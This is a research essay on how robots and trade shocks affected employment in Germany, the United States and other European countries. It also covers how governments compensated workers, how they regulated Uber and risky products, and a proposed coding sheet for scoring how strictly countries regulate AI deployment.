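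In the published version of *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) confirm that the 6.2 figure for the United States is local. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers a region's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points, or about six workers per robot, but lowers the national rate by only 0.2 points, or 3.3 workers per robot. The national effect is smaller because robots in one region make goods cheaper everywhere else, and the profits go to owners across the country. A comparison between regions misses these gains, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to add them back. Multiplying the number of American robots by six therefore overstates the national loss by nearly a factor of two.

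The German national total does not include this correction. Firms installed 130,428 robots in Germany over the twenty years. At 2.12 manufacturing jobs lost per robot, that comes to about 276,500 jobs, or 23 per cent of the decline in manufacturing employment. The revised paper lowers the loss to 1.7 jobs per robot, which reduces the total to about 222,000 jobs, or 18 per cent of the decline.

The German finding of no net loss is also imprecise. The revised paper's central estimate for all jobs is a gain of 0.3 per robot, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 4.6 using ordinary standard errors. Standard errors that allow for regions with similar industries moving together narrow the range to between a loss of 1.9 and a gain of 2.5. Both ranges exclude the American local loss of six, so German regions probably did better, but the wider range still allows for a sizeable loss.

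### Where the new service jobs came from

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe two opposing effects of robots. Robots take over tasks that people used to do, which destroys jobs (displacement). They also lower costs, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that robots can't do, at the same plant or elsewhere (a productivity effect, which leads to reallocation). In American regions, displacement was the larger effect, and job losses spread because people who lost jobs or took pay cuts spent less in local shops.

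In Germany, Dauth and colleagues find that nearly all the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained almost nothing. Robots also did not cause mass layoffs, so German regions avoided much of the fall in local spending that hurt American ones.

Some of the new service jobs may be existing manufacturing jobs that were outsourced. When a car factory hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaners' jobs are counted as service jobs, even if the same people do the same work. Dauth and colleagues suggest that automation may have sped up this kind of outsourcing. If it did, the regional figures overstate both displacement and reallocation, although the total is unaffected.

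Several other explanations don't involve works councils or unions. Robots displaced workers at a similar rate across industries, but only robots in car factories brought the gains in services. Dauth and colleagues connect this to Germany's large car exports, since a cost saving creates more work when a firm has more customers. Germany also builds robots, so some Germans gained work making them. Five of the twenty largest producers are originally German and one is American. German firms already had almost two robots per thousand workers in 1994, four times the American level, so each new robot may have changed less.

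The German outcome is hard to treat as a stable feature of the country's institutions, because it changed between two decades in which the basic institutions were the same. The 2017 paper finds no notable harm from robots between 1994 and 2004. Between 2004 and 2014 it finds significant overall job losses, especially among people without a university degree, even though robot exposure grew no faster than before.

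### Who bore the cost in Germany

The German data follow individuals, so Dauth and colleagues could break down each sector's gain or loss by where its 2014 workers had been in 1994. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of the region's total 1994 employment.

| Position in 1994 | Manufacturing jobs in 2014 | Other jobs in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
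| At another plant in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In the region's other sector | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Out of work | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

Robots made existing factory workers more likely to stay at their original plant, but less likely to find another factory job if they left. Overall, these workers bore about a sixth of the loss of factory jobs. Young people who had not yet started work bore just over half, because firms created fewer factory jobs for them. Most of these young people never lost a job, but started in services instead of in a factory. The estimated gain in service jobs for young people is larger than their loss in manufacturing.

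Workers who stayed often moved into new occupations, typically with higher pay and less routine work. These occupations accounted for about three-quarters of the extra time that people spent at their original plant. Those who had to leave their employer lost earnings and didn't easily recover. In the 2017 version, Dauth and colleagues argued that machine operators had accepted lower wages in return for security, possibly through their unions and works councils. The 2021 version finds instead that average earnings hardly changed and that workers who stayed gained, which leaves little support for the idea of a wage bargain.

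Robots also changed how young Germans trained. In more exposed regions, the share of people under 30 with a degree rose, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by nearly as much. Hall and Soskice thought apprenticeships helped hold the German model together. If automation draws young people away from them, it is changing the institutions that a forecaster uses to predict the country's next response.

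Some older workers retired early, a response that the earlier papers barely covered. Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues (2025), in *Training or Retiring?*, used employment records to identify people who left work for good after the age of 50 but before the official retirement age. In manufacturing, the share of early retirees was 0.41 percentage points higher in a region at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th, against an average of 16.4 per cent. Most of the extra retirees went straight from work into retirement. In regions exposed to import competition, more people drew unemployment benefit first and then retired.

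Robots have a small effect on early retirement, and some of the robot results lose statistical significance under a stricter method of calculating standard errors. But the effect changes the account of how Germany coped, because it means the public pension system bore part of the cost of automation. The system paid people to leave work without limiting the use of robots. The 2024 Volkswagen agreement uses early retirement in the same way.

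The same study reports that robots increased formal training, though only in services and not in the factories that installed them. The difference between more and less exposed regions is 0.04 points, while an average of 11.7 per cent of workers take a course each year. Bertermann and colleagues didn't observe training by region but estimated it from each industry's national average and the region's initial mix of industries. Two regions with the same initial mix would therefore get the same score even if robots had prompted firms in only one of them to run courses. The result may show only that robot-using regions also tend to have service industries that train a lot.

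### Strong and weak unions

Dauth and colleagues tested the role of institutions by splitting the 402 regions by union membership in 1993. They treat membership as a stand-in for several things that protect existing staff, including bargaining power and active works councils, which can negotiate exceptions to collective agreements to prevent mass layoffs. The effects below are on the same scale as in the previous table, with standard errors in brackets.

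| Manufacturing jobs in 2014, by position in 1994 | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.26 (0.12) | +0.13 (0.08) |
| At another manufacturing plant | −0.26 (0.13) | −0.29 (0.12) |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.13 (0.14) | −0.42 (0.26) |
| All manufacturing jobs | −0.26 (0.28) | −0.75 (0.54) |

Where unions were weaker, the total loss of manufacturing jobs was three times as large, and the effect on staying at the same plant was half as large. Union strength made almost no difference to whether workers who had left their plant found another factory job. This fits the theory, because a works council can protect its own colleagues but can't make another firm hire them.

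The standard errors are large, however. The gap between the two groups in total manufacturing jobs is 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.61 when treating the two halves of the country as independent samples. The gap in staying at the same plant is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.14. Ordinary standard errors are somewhat smaller, but neither gap is close to statistically significant with either kind.

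Even if the true effect of unions on staying is exactly the gap that Dauth and colleagues found, which is the most favourable assumption, the data are only 1.5 to 2 times as likely as they would be if unions made no difference. A forecaster who began at even odds should therefore end up 60 to 67 per cent confident that unions matter.

The pattern also fits the theory less well than the totals suggest. Hiring of young people fell most where unions were weak, which accounts for more than half of the gap between the two groups of regions. The theory predicts the opposite, because institutions that protect existing staff should shift the burden of automation on to newcomers. Strong-union regions may instead have had healthier factories. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that the regions may differ in other ways and that the result isn't necessarily causal. The result holds when they control for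 federal state, and an earlier version that used the Social Democrats' share of the vote in the 1980s gave similar results. That earlier version isn't an independent check, because vote share and union membership are correlated at just above 0.5.

The split also compares German regions, which all have the same national laws on dismissal and works councils. It suggests that local union strength may matter even where the law is the same. It can't show how much of the difference between Germany and the United States comes from institutions. For AI, it is more relevant to whether workplaces can apply rules than to how strict those rules are, and even there it will apply only in part, because AI affects far more office work than robots did.

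### Eight European countries

With only two countries to compare, any difference between them could explain why one did better. *Automation and Adjustment in Europe* (Chen and Frey, 2021) applied the regional method across Europe. The published version, *Robots and reshoring* (Chen and Frey, 2024), covers eight countries. It omits France, for which the earlier version had only 22 regions.

The table uses the 2021 estimates, which control for Chinese imports. Each estimate is the effect, in percentage points, of one more robot per thousand workers on the share of the population in work. Each range is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.

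| Country | Hall and Soskice's type | Estimate | Standard error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | ambiguous | −0.42 | 0.14 | −0.69 to −0.15 |
| Norway | coordinated | −3.22 | 1.53 | −6.2 to −0.2 |
| United Kingdom | liberal | −0.94 | 0.53 | −2.0 to +0.1 |
| Germany | coordinated | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.17 to +0.01 |
| Spain | ambiguous | +0.03 | 0.08 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Sweden | coordinated | −0.59 | 0.51 | −1.6 to +0.4 |
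| Finland | coordinated | +0.07 | 0.53 | −1.0 to +1.1 |
| Denmark | coordinated | +1.06 | 1.26 | −1.4 to +3.5 |

Chen and Frey conclude that robots reduced total employment in Italy, Norway and the United Kingdom, and find no significant effect in the other five countries. The British estimate is barely significant in this version but clearer in the 2024 article. The three countries with losses are a liberal economy (the United Kingdom), a coordinated economy (Norway) and one that Hall and Soskice couldn't classify (Italy). Welfare regimes don't explain the pattern any better, because Norway is as social democratic as Denmark and Sweden, where the effect was not significant.

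Of the five countries without a significant loss, only Germany and Spain have estimates precise enough to exclude a loss as large as the American 0.39 points. The standard errors for Sweden, Finland and Denmark are so large that robots could have done as much damage there as in the United States without the method detecting it. Sweden's central estimate is a bigger loss than Italy's. Four of the five countries are coordinated economies, but this is weak evidence in favour of coordination, because Germany is the only one of the four where the data exclude a loss on the American scale, and Spain did equally well without German institutions.

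The Norwegian estimate is implausibly large. Converted the same way as the US estimate, it would mean more than 50 jobs lost for every robot. Chen and Frey suggest that the first robots in a country reduce employment the most, because Norway and Britain had very few. The average region in either country gained only about 0.3 robots per thousand workers, compared with 2.2 in Italy and Spain, so estimating the effect of one more robot per thousand workers means extrapolating far beyond what most Norwegian regions experienced. At the average exposure, the estimate implies a fall of about one percentage point in the employment rate, during a period when Norway's rate rose by about 12 points.

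In *Intersecting Shocks*, Bennett and Johnsen (2025) followed Norwegian men who were under 50 in 2000. Each additional robot per thousand workers cut the earnings of manufacturing workers without a college education by 3.2 per cent, and construction workers who did similar tasks lost about as much. The largest losses fell on people who also faced competition from new immigrants after the European Union expanded in 2004. These people mostly kept working, but in lower-paid service jobs or at firms that paid less. Taxes and transfers made up little of the loss, even though Norway has coordinated wage bargaining and generous benefits.

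The Italian result is disputed. In *Robots and employment*, a Bank of Italy paper with data up to 2016, Dottori (2020) finds no harmful effect on employment, either across local labour markets or for individual workers. Chen and Frey's Italian data run from 1991 to 2011, ending just after the financial crisis, while the data for most of their other countries end in 2007. Both studies use robot growth in other European countries as an instrument. Chen and Frey warn that differences in sources and periods make comparisons between countries uncertain.

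Chen and Frey write that gains in other sectors seem to have offset the lost factory jobs in countries without an overall decline. Their 2024 estimates show this clearly only for Spain, where robots reduced manufacturing employment and raised employment elsewhere by a slightly larger amount. For Germany, the estimated effect on employment outside manufacturing is −0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.03. This fails to reproduce the growth in services that Dauth and colleagues' account depends on, but it doesn't refute that account, which draws on fuller records and a longer period.

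In their 2024 article, Chen and Frey offer two explanations for the differences between countries and find some support for both. Some countries invested more in other technologies that create jobs alongside robots, and robots led some firms to bring production back from abroad. Neither factor is a feature of welfare regimes, although a country's institutions could influence its investment. Chen and Frey leave the relative importance of education, taxes and collective bargaining to later research.

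An earlier study by the economists Graetz and Michaels, published in 2018, compared industries rather than regions in 17 countries. Chen and Frey report that it found no significant effect of robots on total hours worked. Productivity and wages rose, but low-skilled workers lost out. This average is a useful check on fears of mass unemployment, but it can't show whether the effect differed by welfare regime, because losses in one group of countries and gains in another could cancel out. Comparing industries also misses jobs that robots create outside the industries that use them, which is where Dauth and colleagues found the German gains.

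Studies of individual firms find more favorable employment effects almost everywhere. Acemoglu (2025) notes that firms adopting robots tend to expand employment in France, Spain, Canada, Denmark and the United States, which together include every type of economy. However, adopters are usually more productive to begin with, and they may grow by taking customers from rivals that then cut jobs. Robots can therefore appear to create jobs in firm-level studies even when they reduce employment in the surrounding region.

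All these regional estimates also come from a period when robots were much scarcer. According to Acemoglu, the Netherlands had 68 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2014 and 209 in 2020. *Automation and Jobs* (Mammadov, 2026) uses data on 32 European countries up to 2019 and associates robots with lower employment in routine-intensive activities, but these are correlations across industries. Repeating Chen and Frey's comparison with data from the 2010s would capture a wider range of robot exposure across regions in Denmark, Sweden and Finland. It might show whether these countries' institutions protected jobs or whether there were too few robots in the earlier data to tell.

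## What governments did about earlier economic and technological shocks

When imports or machines put people out of work, a government can respond in three ways. It can compensate them with benefits, retraining or pay for lost hours. It can protect domestic producers with tariffs and quotas. Or it can regulate who may use the technology and on what terms. The United States and Germany both relied mainly on compensation, though Germany spent far more on it, and the United States later added tariffs. Neither country limited how many robots a firm could install, and no other rich country seems to have done so. A forecaster can therefore learn much about compensation from these shocks but almost nothing about restrictions on technology. Technologies that governments did regulate are a better guide to AI rules, but welfare regime type has a mixed record of predicting how governments regulated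 them.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and needed union support. It gave extra help to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019) describes how it worked in its last years. A group of workers, or their union, employer or state, first had to petition the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. A group could qualify if competing imports had risen while its firm's sales or output fell, if the firm had moved the work abroad, or if the firm supplied a firm whose workers already qualified. Each worker then applied for benefits at a local job centre.

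Those benefits were generous by American standards. The programme paid for training and gave people in training up to 130 weeks of income support, including ordinary unemployment benefit. A tax credit covered 72.5 per cent of health insurance premiums. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could claim half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. But TAA covered only jobs lost to trade, so a welder replaced by a robot had only ordinary unemployment insurance. The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending the programme to jobs lost to technology.

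*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) shows that the number of people helped by the US trade adjustment programme depended heavily on who was running it. Officials approved none of the 26 petitions that workers filed in the first six years. Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was then stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in 1981 and 1982. The United States was a liberal market economy throughout, so its regime type can't account for these swings.

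Between 2004 and 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Leibenluft compares this with up to 2 million jobs lost to Chinese imports, which is slightly unfair because those losses are a total for several years. At 130,000 a year, TAA would have covered 1.3 million people in a decade, although many of them had lost jobs to trade with other countries. The low number in training is stronger evidence that the programme was too small.

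Better methods have improved the evidence on whether Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) helped the people it reached. In a 2012 evaluation, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers over four years. By the end of that period, participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they hadn't made up the pay they lost while training. Mathematica put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant. However, the four years included the Great Recession, and people who chose the programme may have had worse prospects to begin with.

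The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided that second problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022). The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved many more than others. Comparing similar groups of workers who got different decisions by luck therefore isolates the effect of the programme. Leibenluft reports that the workers Hyman studied gave up about $10,000 in pay while retraining but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded only in states where training was short. Hyman and two colleagues also compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance, and found that the payments raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought the government more revenue than they cost.

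Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) ended because the 2015 law contained an expiry date. The U.S. Department of Labor hasn't been able to certify new petitions since 1 July 2022, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. About 200,000 laid-off workers have since applied and received nothing, according to the Office of Sen. John Fetterman's *Fetterman, Colleagues Push to Revive Successful Program*. In March 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill to revive the programme, but it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

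### Disability pay and tariffs

Most of the public money that reached American regions hurt by Chinese imports came through general programmes. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) estimated that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker raised annual government transfers by about $58 per resident. Disability insurance accounted for about $8 of this and Trade Adjustment Assistance for less than 25 cents. Annual wage income fell by roughly $550 per adult, so transfers replaced about a tenth of the loss. Like early retirement in Germany, disability insurance paid people to leave the labour force, and recipients generally lose it if they return to substantial work, so it is a poor way to help people adjust.

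The United States made little use of trade protection while Chinese imports were surging. The terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 let other members limit sudden surges in its exports, and Leibenluft criticises the failure to use these safeguards. Large tariffs came about a decade after the worst of the shock. In 2018 and 2019 the Trump administration raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from about 3 per cent to about 20 per cent. The Biden administration kept these tariffs and in 2024 raised the rate on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. Much broader tariffs followed in 2025. Autor, Beck, Dorn and Hanson found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had not raised employment in the industries they protected, but had won the Republicans votes in the places where those industries were concentrated.

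### Short-time work and the Hartz reforms

Germany's best-known response to a fall in orders is short-time work, or *Kurzarbeit*. A firm cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing them, and the unemployment insurance fund replaces 60 per cent of the net pay they lose, or 67 per cent for parents. Suppose a firm halves the hours of an employee who normally takes home €2,400 a month. Ignoring tax, the employer pays €1,200 and the fund adds €720, so the employee receives €1,920. If the firm has a works council, the council must agree to the cut in hours. It must also agree before the firm installs equipment that can monitor staff, so the same body deals with compensation and workplace technology.

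German law allows ordinary short-time work only when the loss of work is temporary. That suits a recession, but not a permanently cheaper foreign rival or software that has permanently taken over part of a job. For permanent cuts, Germany has a separate form of short-time pay that supports people for up to a year while they look for another job. Ordinary short-time work is therefore unlikely to absorb many job losses from AI, even though it is the policy people most often associate with the German model.

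Germany also spends much more than the United States on active labour market policy. The table's figures are rounded, and those for active policy exclude short-time pay.

| Programme | Amount | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| United States, TAA, 2019 | $0.79 billion | 0.004% |
| United States, all active policy, 2019 | about $20 billion | about 0.1% |
| Germany, short-time pay, 2009 | about €5 billion | about 0.2% |
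| Germany, short-time pay, 2020 | about €22 billion | about 0.6% |
| Germany, active policy, around 2000 | about €25 billion | over 1% |
| Germany, active policy, 2019 | over €20 billion | 0.6 to 0.7% |

The figures for short-time pay come from two deep recessions. Nearly 1.5 million people were on the scheme at its 2009 peak and nearly 6 million at its 2020 peak. In ordinary years it costs very little. In 2020 the United States began lending firms what became about $800 billion to keep staff on their payrolls, and it later forgave most of the loans. A liberal welfare state can evidently compensate on a huge scale in an emergency, but the United States had no standing scheme for doing so.

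German compensation also became less generous for many people. The four Hartz laws, named after the Volkswagen manager whose commission proposed them, took effect between January 2003 and January 2005. They loosened the rules on agency work and low-paid part-time jobs and reorganised the employment offices. The last and most disputed law replaced an earnings-related benefit, which the long-term unemployed could draw indefinitely, with a flat means-tested one, initially €345 a month in western Germany plus housing costs. A related reform cut the maximum period on unemployment insurance from 32 months to 12, or 18 for people aged 55 and over.

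These changes matter for classifying Germany because Esping-Andersen's score of 27.7 describes its benefits in 1980, and the country has since moved closer to the liberal model for the long-term unemployed. Part of the fall in active labour market spending reflects lower unemployment, but the reforms also shifted money away from long training courses and public job schemes.

Germany has less freedom to protect its producers because the EU sets its tariffs. In October 2024, when its carmakers feared Chinese retaliation, the German government voted against extra EU duties on Chinese electric cars.

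### Did any state restrict robots?

Rich countries have long had safety rules for industrial robots, such as requirements for fences and emergency stops, and German works councils have a right to information when a firm plans new equipment. These rules affect how firms use robots, but no rich country seems to have capped the number of robots or taxed them to save jobs. Two episodes came close enough for journalists to describe them as moves towards a robot tax.

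In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee put forward a draft resolution by Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, in its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). A clause in the preamble stated that a tax on the work robots do, or a fee for using them, "should be examined" as a way to pay for retraining people whose jobs they had taken, though the draft didn't propose a robot tax outright. Another paragraph raised the possibility of a basic income. Much of the rest dealt with who is liable when a robot injures someone and with a register of advanced robots.

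In February, the full Parliament adopted the liability proposals and rejected the robot tax, a decision the robotics industry welcomed, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017). Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported that Parliament also rejected basic income, which Delvaux blamed on a "coalition of the right". The resolution wasn't binding on the European Commission, which proposes EU laws.

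Parliament was therefore willing to ask for rules on physical harm from robots, but not for a levy on robots that replaced workers. The levy would mainly have financed compensation, although it would also have made robots more expensive. Delvaux's complaint suggests that members divided more by party than by type of economy. A breakdown of the vote by country would show whether members from coordinated economies were more supportive of the levy.

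The other episode was in Korea, which gave firms a tax credit for buying automation equipment. In August 2017 the government proposed to reduce it. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon 2017) described this as a move that might slow automation. From 2018 the credit fell from 5 to 3 per cent of equipment cost for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 per cent for large ones, while small firms kept their 7 per cent. According to Robotics Law Journal (2017), the same proposal extended the credit, which was due to expire at the end of 2017, to 2019. The government therefore continued to subsidise automation, but at a lower rate for medium-sized and large firms.

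*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026), a dissertation that includes a joint study of the reform, traces it to a new president who took office after an impeachment and wanted to reduce inequality and tax breaks for large companies. The reform was not meant to protect jobs from robots.

Braun and four co-authors estimate that Korean industries cut robot installations by 28 per cent relative to the same industries in Japan. That looks surprisingly large, because the reform raised the price of a robot by only about 2 per cent for the firms it affected, and only about a quarter of large firms had used the credit. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that slowed investment in Korea relative to Japan after 2017. A comparison within Korea is more convincing. Affected firms cut their investment by about 3 percentage points of total assets relative to unaffected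 ones. Employment didn't change measurably on average, though it rose at firms that could borrow easily. This suggests that even a mild disincentive can slow automation, but it doesn't show that the policy saves many jobs.

### What compensation implies for a forecast

No country restricted robots to save jobs, and the chance of a restriction was close to zero in both coordinated and liberal economies. We therefore can't learn from the robot shock whether coordinated economies are more inclined to impose such restrictions.

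Robots displaced many German factory workers, yet governments of both left and right let firms keep installing them. Forecasters therefore have reason to start by doubting that any rich country, whatever its welfare regime, will limit AI mainly to protect jobs.

American research provides some evidence that generous compensation reduces demand for restriction. Leibenluft reports a study by the political scientists Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc, which used 25 years of data and found that counties with more successful Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) petitions were less likely to ask for tariffs. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election voters punished the incumbent party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where the government had turned down more applications for help. But both studies compare counties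 within one country and concern trade, and counties with well-organised unions may both win more petitions and differ politically in other ways.

A comparison of countries weakly supports the same conclusion. The United States gave its workers little compensation and then turned to tariffs, while Germany compensated its workers more and opposed extra duties on Chinese cars. If coordinated economies were simply more inclined to restrict, Germany should have been the more restrictive of the two. But a simpler explanation is that German carmakers sell many cars in China and had more to lose from a trade war.

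This may also explain the lack of restrictions on robots. Most robots work in factories that compete internationally, so a country that limited them alone would have raised its exporters' costs. AI in hiring, credit or public services is often used by businesses or offices that foreign rivals can't easily undercut, so a government can restrict it with less economic harm. The likeliest reasons for restricting it are discrimination, unsafe decisions and loss of privacy, which are closer to the harms that led the European Parliament to ask for liability rules than to the job losses that failed to persuade it to support a tax. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to how countries regulated risky products and disruptive services than to how they treated displaced workers.

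### Uber in the United States, Germany and Sweden

The ride-hailing company Uber is a useful case because it reached many countries within a few years with much the same service. Its cheapest option let people without a commercial licence carry passengers in their own cars. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, compared the responses of the United States, Germany and Sweden. Most American cities and states changed their rules to let Uber operate. Germany enforced its existing rules and nearly shut the company down. Sweden stopped the unlicensed service but adapted its taxi rules so that Uber could continue with licensed drivers.

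A forecaster using Hall and Soskice's types would expect the United States to welcome Uber and both Germany and Sweden to resist it, but Thelen points out that Sweden doesn't fit. The earlier state of the taxi market is no better a guide. American cities had regulated taxis heavily, and a New York taxi permit cost about $1.3 million in 2014, while Sweden had removed its limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990.

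Thelen's explanation is that the same company caused a different dispute in each country. To trace those disputes, she coded 631 newspaper articles published up to June 2016. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mention a group. A dash means the group wasn't among that country's five most mentioned.

| Group | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi industry | 23% | 58% | 20% |
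| City governments | 28% | 11% | – |
| National government | – | 11% | 36% |
| Tax authorities | – | – | 28% |
| Unions | 15% | 4% | 8% |

American taxi companies fought Uber city by city. Uber launched first and asked its customers to lobby politicians. When New York's mayor proposed a cap on its cars, it added a button to its app for complaining to the city. Some state legislatures overruled cities that wanted stricter rules. Unions argued that the drivers were employees, but that dispute dragged on in the courts while Uber grew. Collier, Dubal and Carter studied these disputes in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* and call the pattern "disruptive regulation".

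German taxi companies belong to national associations, and they acted before Uber had many drivers or customers. Uber launched its unlicensed service in Berlin in April 2014. By September a court had granted a taxi-hailing company a nationwide injunction against it, and another ruling in March 2015 confirmed the ban. Unions hardly took part because the service ended before its drivers' status became an issue.

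In Sweden the dispute over Uber was about tax. Uber collected fares through the Netherlands, so the Swedish tax office couldn't see what drivers earned. Swedish health care and pensions depend heavily on taxes and don't require a person to be an employee, so unions cared more about unpaid tax than about employment status. They joined taxi firms and the tax authorities in demanding that drivers pay tax. A government commission then recommended equipment that would report fares from the app directly to the tax office.

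Welfare regimes explain what the Swedish dispute was about better than how it ended. Thelen notes that the argument in Denmark, another social democratic welfare state, was also mainly about tax. But Denmark passed a taxi law in 2017 that required fare meters and seat sensors, and Uber left the country.

The gap between Germany and Sweden has also narrowed. Uber has returned to many German cities by working with licensed hire-car firms, so both countries now exclude unlicensed drivers and allow the app. By that measure, Hall and Soskice's types fit the two countries better than they did in 2018. Britain does not fit, since it is a liberal economy and its Uber drivers also need a licence. On this question, the United States differs from Europe more clearly than liberal economies differ from coordinated ones.

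Two features of the German case affect how far it applies to AI. First, Germany wrote no new law to stop Uber. A well-organised trade went to court with an old one, so the outcome depended more on the ability to use existing rules than on support for new ones. Second, the trade was defending itself against an outside competitor, whereas established employers are the ones who want software to rank job applicants or schedule shifts. Their associations are therefore likely to lobby for looser rules, so strong trade organisation, which kept Uber out of Germany, could weaken restrictions on workplace AI. The EU's later rules on platform work, which include limits on managing people by algorithm, had to overcome similar opposition.

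### When the United States was the stricter regulator

In *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel (2012) found that American rules on health, safety and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules have more often been stricter since. In an article for The Regulatory Review (2012), he writes that the United States was tougher in the earlier period on pesticides, car emissions, new drugs and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since then, he writes, the EU has banned hormones in beef, restricted genetically modified crops and required extensive safety data on industrial chemicals, while the United States has done less or nothing.

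The United States was a liberal market economy and Germany a coordinated one in both 1975 and 2005. A forecaster using regime type would have expected the United States, with its preference for markets, to have weaker rules than Germany in both years. That forecast would have been wrong in 1975 and right in 2005, so regime type can't explain the reversal.

Vogel attributes the reversal to three developments. First, public alarm about risks became more frequent and intense in Europe than in the United States. Second, Republicans in Congress turned against environmental regulation in the 1990s, although both American parties had supported it and President Nixon had overseen some of its largest expansions. In Europe, many centre-right politicians continued to support strict rules. Third, American courts and agencies began to demand more scientific evidence of harm before approving a new rule,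 while European officials, after several failures that people blamed on lax regulation, adopted the precautionary principle, which allows them to restrict a product while its risks are still uncertain. Public alarm, party positions and standards of evidence can all change within a decade or so, much faster than wage bargaining or pension systems usually do.

Regime type predicts policy preferences better inside the EU. Vogel names Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Austria, Finland and Sweden as the members that pushed for stricter environmental standards. All six are on Hall and Soskice's list of coordinated economies, and Belgium is the only EU member on that list that Vogel leaves out. These countries are also rich and northern, which might explain their preferences just as well, and Britain, a liberal economy, often supported them. Still, this is some evidence that coordinated economies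 favour strict rules when the EU sets requirements for all its members.

Vogel's reversal may also be smaller than his examples suggest, because they are mostly well-known disputes. In a 2005 study, James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues picked 100 risks at random from their list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly Europe and the United States had regulated each from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference over the whole period and only a modest shift towards stricter European rules after about 1990. The most common pattern was no change in relative strictness. A forecaster who knows only that a new technology is risky should therefore expect a smaller gap between Europe and the United States than the fights over beef and genetically modified crops suggest.

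The American side of the comparison also depends on whether the federal government or a state passes the rules. Vogel found that as Congress stopped passing strict standards, many states, above all California, adopted rules modelled on European ones. Some large companies then applied European standards to all their products, including those sold in the United States. A forecast of American AI rules based only on federal law would miss the states, whose rules are the most likely to make a liberal market economy look strict.

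## Measuring how strictly a state regulates AI deployment

Testing whether a country's type of economy predicts its AI rules requires a measure of how strict those rules are. On the 0-to-18 scale below, Germany scores 16 in December 2026 and the US federal government scores 5. Most of Germany's points come from EU data protection law, which also applies in the other 26 member states. Rules that take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027 will give some Americans much stronger protection than the federal score indicates.

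### A coding sheet

The sheet divides strictness into six lines worth up to 3 points each. A seventh line, the date, decides whether a rule counts yet.

| Line | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | nothing | guidance only | binds public bodies only, or asks firms only to cooperate | specific duties bind private deployers |
| Scope (hiring, management, credit, public services) | none | one field | two or three | all four |
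| Duties on deployers (tell people, assess risks beforehand, put a trained person in charge, monitor or keep records) | none | one duty | two or three | all four |
| Rights of affected people | none | correct the data, or opt out | explanation or human review if software alone decided | the same even if software only assisted |
| Workers' say over adoption | none | employer must inform them | employer must consult them | employer needs their consent |
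| Penalties | none | fixed fines | fixed fines and lawsuits by people harmed | fines set as a share of turnover |
| Date in force | A rule earns points only from the day it applies | | | |

A rule counts if the use of software triggers it, whether or not its text mentions AI. For example, a duty to explain automated decisions counts, but a ban on racial discrimination in hiring doesn't, because it applies equally to a manager reading paper forms. Without this restriction, the sheet would mostly measure how strict a country's employment and consumer law is in general.

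A rule that covers only one of the four fields, or only one industry, gets at most 1 point on each of the later lines. Otherwise a detailed rule for government offices could score as high as one that also binds banks and employers. Where several laws apply in the same place, the coder uses the highest score among them on each line.

The sheet leaves out bans because those in force mostly cover practices that few employers or lenders use. It weights the six lines equally, which is arbitrary, so the separate lines are more informative than the total.

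### Why counting laws misleads

A simpler measure would count each country's AI laws or strategies, but the count could include laws that never applied to anyone. AI Law Tracker, a website on American state legislation, tracks 1,288 laws but lists only eight states as enforcing any. Its summary of deadlines gives a January 2027 start date for Colorado's 2024 AI act, although the governor signed a narrower replacement in May 2026.

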